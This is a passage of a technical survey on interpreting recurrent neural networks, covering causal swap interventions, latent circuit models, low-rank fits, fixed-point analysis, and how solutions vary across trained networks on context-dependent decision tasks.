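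The two sides disagree less than a reader might think from the papers' titles. Geiger is also an author of the conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), and both sides accept that the swaps really change the output. Someone studying an RNN mainly needs to know whether the swap works through activity that normally varies, and the random-layer result is the best reason to check. Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening at a bottleneck, where all the information has to pass. An RNN's state is a bottleneck, but the three-unit and RNN examples show that this alone doesn't prevent the problem.

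A practical check is to split the direction into the part that lies within the network's ordinary activity and the part that doesn't, then swap activity along each part separately. In the RNN example, the first part is g, and swapping activity along it has no effect.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

A successful swap is weaker evidence of how a network works when the method has more freedom to choose what to swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) consider methods that can transform a network's activity with any reversible function, swap some of the transformed values, and then reverse the transformation. They prove that such a function can make almost any network appear to implement almost any algorithm for its task.

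The proof's main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different states and that, for any given output, each layer has a state that can produce it. If every input leads to a unique state, a sufficiently flexible function can identify the input from the state. It can then rearrange the activity to give whatever output the algorithm requires, performing the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

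They also tested this in experiments. One task gives a network four short lists of numbers and asks whether "are the first two equal?" has the same answer as "are the last two equal?". With a flexible nonlinear function, over 80 per cent of swaps in an untrained network produced the output predicted by a two-step algorithm. On a version of the name task, the figure was 100 per cent for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear functions, the match approached 100 per cent only in the fully trained model.

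The theorem guarantees only that a suitable function exists. A researcher might not be able to learn it from limited data, and it might not work on new inputs. But the experiments measured success on held-out examples, so ordinary cross-validation did not expose the problem. Running the same search on an untrained network exposed it, and any study that optimises a subspace for its effect should report that comparison.

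### Swapping a count between trials

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) give a good example of swaps supporting an interpretation in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained GRUs and LSTMs, two common kinds of gated RNN, on a counting task. The network saw between 1 and 20 items, followed by a trigger, and then had to produce the same number of responses and stop. They left the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to test whether the networks could generalise.

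They compared two programs that could solve the task. The "up-down" program keeps one count, which rises with each item and falls with each response. It stops when the count reaches zero. The "up-up" program counts items and responses separately and stops when the counts are equal. Both programs also track whether the trigger has appeared.

To test the up-down program, they used DAS to find a rotation of the network's state that put the count into its own block of coordinates. They then swapped that block between trials. Suppose one trial has reached five items, and another has reached two and has one more to come. If we copy the count from the first trial into the second, the network should produce six responses instead of three. They trained the rotation on 10,000 swaps and tested it on others. A swap counted as a success only if every later response was correct.

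When the items and responses used different symbols, swaps fitted the up-down program better than the up-up program. A PCA plot of one GRU also suggested the up-down program, since the state moved along a line as items appeared, jumped sideways at the trigger, and moved back along a parallel line during the responses. The success rate of the swaps was near zero early in training and rose with the network's accuracy, so the rotation was not fitting the program to an untrained network.

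The results were less clear when the items and responses used the same symbol. Swaps based on a rotation often failed. The PCA plot also differed, with the state jumping back after the trigger to the start of a parallel line and moving in the same direction as before. Grant and colleagues then allowed any reversible linear map, which can read a variable along one axis and write it along another, as dPCA does. Success rose above 95 per cent for both the up-down and up-up programs. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, so a linear map can convert one description into the other. Grant and colleagues therefore conclude only that a single count can be recovered and controlled, not that these networks keep one.

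They also swapped individual units. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units followed the count closely during a trial, and anyone looking at their activity would probably have picked them as the network's counter. Swapping both produced the predicted behaviour only 39.9 per cent of the time, and the errors showed no consistent pattern.

Even in the networks that fitted the up-down program best, the count was less exact than a variable in a computer program. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, possibly because the networks were trained more on small numbers, which occur in every count to 20.

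## Checks against the network's connections and dynamics

An intervention can show that a network uses part of its activity without showing how the connections use it, and a projection doesn't show this either. dPCA produces one curve per component and condition, but the fit doesn't predict how one component will change another. Suppose the motion curves shrink after the cue "colour". The context component might be inhibiting the motion component through the recurrent weights, or the two might change together for some other reason. The plot would look the same in both cases.

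To tell these apart, we can fit a small model whose variables act on one another through explicit connections, then look for the same connections in the network's weights.

### The latent circuit model

Langdon and Engel designed the latent circuit model for this purpose. It describes the activity h(t) of a large network using a circuit of a few nodes with activity c(t):

c(t+1) = 0.8c(t) + 0.2f(w c(t) + u x(t))
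h(t) ≈ Q c(t)
z(t) ≈ v c(t)

The circuit receives the same inputs x(t) as the network. The matrix w holds the connections between nodes, u the input connections and v the output connections. Each column qᵢ of Q is the pattern across the network's units that represents node i. The columns have length one and are at right angles to each other.

For the motion and colour task, the circuit has eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Each input feeds one node and each choice node drives one output, so the node names come from the wiring rather than from a regression on trial labels.

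The fit minimises the following, summed over all trials and time steps:

‖h − Qc‖² + ‖z − vc‖²

If c could take any value and we dropped the second term, this would be PCA. But the circuit has to generate c from the inputs, and the second term requires it to perform the task too.

If the fit were perfect, we could find w inside the network's own weights. While every unit is active, f leaves its input unchanged, so h = Qc requires

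WQc + Ux = Q(wc + ux)

Multiplying both sides by Qᵀ gives QᵀWQ = w and QᵀU = u, if c and x vary enough for us to match the terms separately. The fit doesn't use W, so comparing QᵀWQ with w tests the result independently. By the same relationship, strengthening the circuit's connection from node j to node i by ε corresponds to adding ε qᵢqⱼᵀ to the network's W. The added weights drive node i's pattern in proportion to how strongly node j's pattern is present.

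### Inhibition of the irrelevant stimulus

Earlier regression analyses of monkey recordings and trained networks found that activity represented the irrelevant stimulus almost as strongly as the relevant one. This seemed to rule out the older idea that context inhibits the irrelevant stimulus before it can affect the choice. The motion decoder that Langdon and Engel fitted to their own 50-unit network gave the same impression.

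The latent circuit, which explained 96 per cent of the variance in the network's activity on test data, gave a different result. Its motion and colour nodes excited the matching choice nodes, the colour context node inhibited both motion nodes, and the motion context node inhibited both colour nodes.

A circuit that has to perform the task might develop this inhibition whatever activity it is fitted to. To check, Langdon and Engel fitted 500 new circuits to the network's activity after shuffling it among conditions, while keeping the correct inputs and outputs. These circuits performed the task nearly as well as circuits fitted to the real activity (0.88 against 0.91 on their performance measure), but their connections were significantly less similar to those of the best real fit. In the examples shown, the connections of two real fits correlated at 0.99, and those of a real and a shuffled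 fit at 0.45. The activity therefore determined much of the wiring, although the correlation of 0.45 suggests that the task alone determined some of it. The test compared whole sets of connections, so it doesn't show how much the inhibition depended on the activity.

The next check was against the network's weights. QᵀWQ and the corresponding input and output matrices correlated with the circuit's connections at 0.89. Langdon and Engel then changed W in two ways:

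- They weakened the inhibition from the motion context node to the two colour nodes. The circuit predicted that colour would now influence choices on "motion" trials, and in the network it did.
- They weakened the excitation from the red node to the right choice node. As predicted, the network chose right less often on "colour" trials.

Errors this specific are much better evidence for the inhibition than the quality of the fit.

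Langdon and Engel's earlier comparison with the motion decoder is less conclusive. They take it to suggest that demixing task variables may be the wrong objective for finding behaviourally relevant activity. But they tested an ordinary linear decoder, not dPCA, and pushed the network's activity along the decoder axis. Pushing it along the matching encoder axis would better test whether the network uses the decoded signal.

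They also fitted the model to the monkey recordings, with and without connections between the nodes. The irrelevant stimulus was suppressed along the axes fitted with connections, but much less along those fitted without them, as in the earlier regression studies. Both kinds of axis therefore exist in the same recordings, and which one a researcher finds depends on the method's assumptions.

### Fitting a low-rank network

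Another approach keeps one model unit for every unit in the network and restricts the weights instead. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, fit networks whose recurrent weights have low rank to the trajectories of a trained network. In the simplest case, rank one, the weights are

W = mnᵀ/N

where m and n are lists of N numbers. The recurrent connections then read a single number from the activity, using n, and write it back along m.

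On a version of the motion and colour task, rank-one models reproduced the trajectories of ordinary trained networks and performed the task when connected to the original readout. Networks that kept only the strongest modes of the original weights needed a rank of four or five to do as well. As with Hawes and Nolan's truncation, the rank a task seems to need depends partly on how the researcher reduces the weights.

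The fitted axes were close to those from targeted dimensionality reduction, but the fitted model also provided a possible mechanism for how the network selects the relevant evidence. Valente and colleagues grouped the units by their fitted weights and found two populations with strong inputs from the context cues. These units' responses follow tanh, an S-shaped function whose slope is 1 at zero but only 0.07 at an input of 2. A context cue that pushes a unit's input to 2 therefore almost stops the unit from passing on other signals. Each cue changes the sensitivity of the two populations in opposite directions.

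This account predicts that inactivating one population will impair performance in one context and leave the other intact. Valente and colleagues inactivated the same units in the original network and found the predicted pattern for both populations. The low-rank fit had therefore revealed populations that they could not have seen by inspecting the original weights, W.

Matching trajectories is weaker evidence that a model's connections are right. Valente and colleagues fitted models to low-rank networks with known weights, then compared the fitted and true connectivity, using only the part that affects the dynamics. The correlation was 0.99 on the context task but only 0.63 on a task of comparing two successive stimuli, even though the model for the second task explained 98 per cent of the variance in the trajectories.

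The form of the model also limits the possible explanations. In a rank-one network, recurrent input arrives only along m, so the part of the state along each input axis is a smoothed copy of that input. Context can stop the irrelevant evidence from affecting the choice, but it can't shrink that evidence along its own axis, whereas in the latent circuit it can. Both models fit the same monkey recordings reasonably well, but their published scores are not comparable because the researchers processed the data differently.

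### Ranking directions of the weight matrix

A third method starts from the weights themselves. Krause and colleagues, whose networks needed only about 15 well-chosen components of W, found those components as follows:

1. Take a state that the network visits during the task.
2. Remove one direction a from the output side of the weights, replacing W with W − aaᵀW.
3. Measure how far this moves the network's next state, and find the direction that moves it most.
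4. Repeat at more than 100 states, then combine the results, giving more weight to directions with larger effects.

If r is the units' activity at a given state, removing direction a changes the next state in proportion to |a·Wr|. The best direction is therefore along Wr, the recurrent input at that state, and directions orthogonal to it have no effect there. Over many states, the method amounts to PCA of the recurrent input without subtracting the mean.

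So the ranking reflects effects on the next state, not on the output. In the earlier two-variable network that stored context without using it, the context direction would rank first whenever the stored signal was larger than the evidence. Krause and colleagues note that their method doesn't explicitly require the chosen components to reproduce the output, although their rebuilt network did reproduce it.

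Ranking by performance alone also has problems. One network rebuilt from the 60 highest-variance components of W performed well on two test conditions. Adding the 61st component made trials that should have ended in different choices end in the same one. This component changed the dynamics only slightly near the start of the trial, but the network never corrected the resulting error.

Krause and colleagues also ran the ranking separately for each context. Components found in one context worked poorly in the other, but components found on trials with one choice worked fairly well on trials with the other choice. The network therefore seems to use different parts of W to integrate evidence in the two contexts. Neither the raw weights nor the contributions of individual units revealed this division.

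### Fixed points

Fixed-point analysis describes what the connections do to the state over time. For a constant input x, a fixed point is a state h* that the network maps to itself:

h* = f(W h* + U x + b)

Researchers find fixed points numerically, usually along with slow points, where the state changes very little. Near a fixed point, a small deviation δ evolves approximately as δ(t+1) = Mδ(t), where M is W with each row multiplied by the slope of f for that unit. A deviation along an eigenvector of M shrinks if the eigenvalue's magnitude is less than 1, grows if it is greater than 1, and persists if the eigenvalue is 1. A continuous line of fixed points is a line attractor, which can store a running total as a position along the line.

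This analysis can explain how a motion signal can look the same in both contexts but affect the choice in only one. Let p be the position along a line attractor and s the motion signal:

p(t+1) = p(t) + k s(t)
s(t+1) = 0.5s(t)

A pulse of 1 in s fades as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, whatever the value of k, and moves p by a total of 2k. If context sets k to 0.5 when motion is relevant and to 0 when it is not, the motion curves are identical in the two contexts, but the pulse moves the choice by 1 in the first context and not at all in the second.

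The weights (1, 2k) on p and s give the final effect of any small push. They form the selection vector, which is the left eigenvector of M for the eigenvalue 1. Mante and colleagues had used a selection vector to explain their trained network, and this explanation apparently did not require the network to suppress the irrelevant stimulus. Langdon and Engel found the same mechanism in their 200 networks and argue that it is a local, linear description of the inhibition in their circuits.

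Finding a network's fixed points does not show which connections produce them. The network may also have fixed points that it doesn't use for memory, so it is worth checking that its activity passes near them on ordinary trials.

### Line attractors that are not there

Because researchers don't know the real connections, they often look for fixed points in a model fitted to recorded activity. The fitted model can have a line attractor even when the real circuit has none.

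A chain of 100 units can also store a running total. Each unit passes its activity to the next at every step, and the output is the sum over all units. A pulse of 1 moves down the chain, so the output stays at 1 for 100 steps and then drops to 0. On any trial shorter than 100 steps, the output is identical to a line attractor's. But all the eigenvalues of the chain's weight matrix are 0, and no state except zero activity can persist.

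A linear model with five variables fitted to this circuit has to produce the long memory without a chain, because a chain of five can hold a pulse for only five steps. The obvious solution is an eigenvalue near 1. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, demonstrated this by fitting five-variable models to 5 per cent of the neurons in each of two simulated circuits, a line attractor and a feedforward chain. Both models matched the recorded activity very well, and both contained an approximate line attractor. In each, the slowest time constant was more than 64 times the next slowest; earlier studies had accepted a ratio of 2 as evidence for a line attractor.

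They also derived the result for chains driven by noise. As the chain gets longer while the number of observed neurons stays fixed, the fitted model approaches a short chain whose first unit excites itself with a weight of 1. In the real circuit, that unit receives its input from an unobserved neighbour. The neighbour's slow activity is almost the same as the unit's own, so the fitted model replaces that input with self-excitation.

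Qian and colleagues recovered the right mechanism from 5 per cent of the neurons when the true weights were symmetric, as in a classic line attractor, but errors arose in chains and in some low-rank networks. In nonlinear networks, four different fitting methods produced false limit cycles (closed loops of activity that repeat indefinitely), and adding hidden units to represent the missing neurons did not solve the problem.

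Valente and colleagues report that their rank-one models still reproduced trajectories well when fitted to as few as 1 per cent of a network's units. This is useful for prediction but does not identify the mechanism, because Qian and colleagues' misleading models also reproduced trajectories well.

With full access to an RNN, we can avoid the problem by analysing the network itself. Qian and colleagues show that in the linear case, we can recover the weights exactly by observing every neuron, given unlimited data, noise in every direction and no penalty on the weights. A trained RNN whose activity stays in eight dimensions doesn't meet these conditions, because its activity reveals only what W does to those dimensions. But we already have W, so we can find the network's fixed points and run it for longer than a normal trial. The 100-unit chain would lose its memory after 100 steps, while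 a line attractor would keep it.

Recording every unit is not enough if we then study only a small fitted model. Researchers commonly choose the fewest variables that explain most of the variance, and Qian and colleagues warn that this favours attractors over chains. The latent circuit has only eight nodes, so checking it against the RNN's weights is essential. Langdon and Engel couldn't make those checks for the monkey recordings. They found that the irrelevant stimulus was less suppressed on error trials, which supports their account but doesn't test the connections.

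### Do other networks find the same solution?

Even a correct account of one network may not apply to another trained on the same task. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks from different random starts and fitted 100 latent circuits to each, keeping the best ten. Circuits fitted to the same network had nearly identical connections, with a mean correlation of 0.98. Their connections varied about four times as much across all the networks as between fits to a single network, and formed three clusters.

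In the largest cluster, the circuits treated left and right evidence about equally. In the other two, the irrelevant stimulus shifted activity towards one choice, and an opposite bias in the response to the relevant stimulus compensated for it. Context inhibited the irrelevant stimulus in all three clusters.

That agreement is good evidence about networks trained in this way. It also held in networks with less restricted inputs and other response functions. But the 200 networks shared the same noise level and penalty on activity, and Stroud and colleagues found that these settings affect how much irrelevant information a network keeps.

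Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied such settings more systematically. They trained 3,400 RNNs on four tasks: remembering binary signals, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking position from speed and direction. For each setting they trained 50 networks to a similar error, then measured how much the networks differed in three respects:

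- **Dynamics.** They fitted a linear rule for predicting each network's next state and compared the rules after the best possible rotation.
- **Weights.** They compared the recurrent weights after matching up the units as closely as possible.
- **Behaviour.** They tested the networks on longer trials or delays than in training and measured the spread of their errors.

| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
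| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| More feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Larger network | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

In feature learning, training substantially changes the network's internal activity instead of relying mostly on the random patterns present at the start. The result for larger networks holds when the amount of feature learning stays constant. Otherwise, larger networks tend to do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics more varied.

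These results suggest that simple tasks and small networks, which are convenient to analyse, also allow the most variation in dynamics between networks. Huang and colleagues found that these factors did not affect the geometry of the activity in the same way as the dynamics, so two networks whose projections look different may be doing much the same thing. The results also show that networks with similar dynamics can have very different weights, and that networks with similar dynamics in training can behave differently on longer trials.

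### Shared does not mean necessary

Even if every trained network has the same structure, the task may have other solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* introduces a method for finding them. The method trains one network normally, then trains a second with a penalty on how well its activity linearly predicts the activity of the first. A third network is trained to differ from both. The penalty ignores activity along the readout direction, since all the networks must produce the same output.

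The direction of the prediction matters. If the penalty instead measured how well the first network's activity predicted the second's, training could improve the score by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity to the second network without changing its computation from the original solution.

On a context task that required a running total of the relevant signal, all the normally trained networks learned the same solution, with one line attractor for each context. This held across ten random starts at each of four initial weight scales. Both stimuli appeared in both contexts along regression axes and along axes taken from the input weights. This contrasts with the suppression in Langdon and Engel's networks, but the two studies used different response functions and training objectives, so it is hard to tell which difference is responsible.

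The penalised networks solved the task with oscillations. Their fixed points were unstable, and the networks did not use them directly to store the total on ordinary trials. A linear decoder was worse at identifying the context, but a nonlinear one still could. On another task that required remembering an angle, the direction that best predicted the angle rotated during the delay. A projection onto an axis fitted at one moment would therefore miss the memory later, even though the network still held it.

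The normally trained networks usually performed better than the alternatives under the training conditions, but one alternative did moderately better on the context task when the inputs were very noisy. Ordinary training therefore favoured line attractors, although other solutions also work.

*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2025) shows mathematically that, under assumptions supported by monkey and rat data, any network performing this kind of context task uses some combination of three dynamical solutions. Rats trained on the task differed substantially in neural activity and behaviour, although all performed well. According to the paper on alternative solutions, the trained RNNs in the rat study covered only one corner of the range compatible with the neural data. Agreement among RNNs is therefore weak evidence that an animal uses the same mechanism.

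A structure found in only one network can still be important, because that network may depend on it, and it shows that the task can be solved that way. To claim that the task requires the structure, we would need a proof or a serious attempt to train networks without it. For example, we could penalise networks during training for suppressing the irrelevant stimulus. If they still learned the task, suppression would not be necessary. If they failed, suppression might be necessary, or the penalty might just have made training too difficult.
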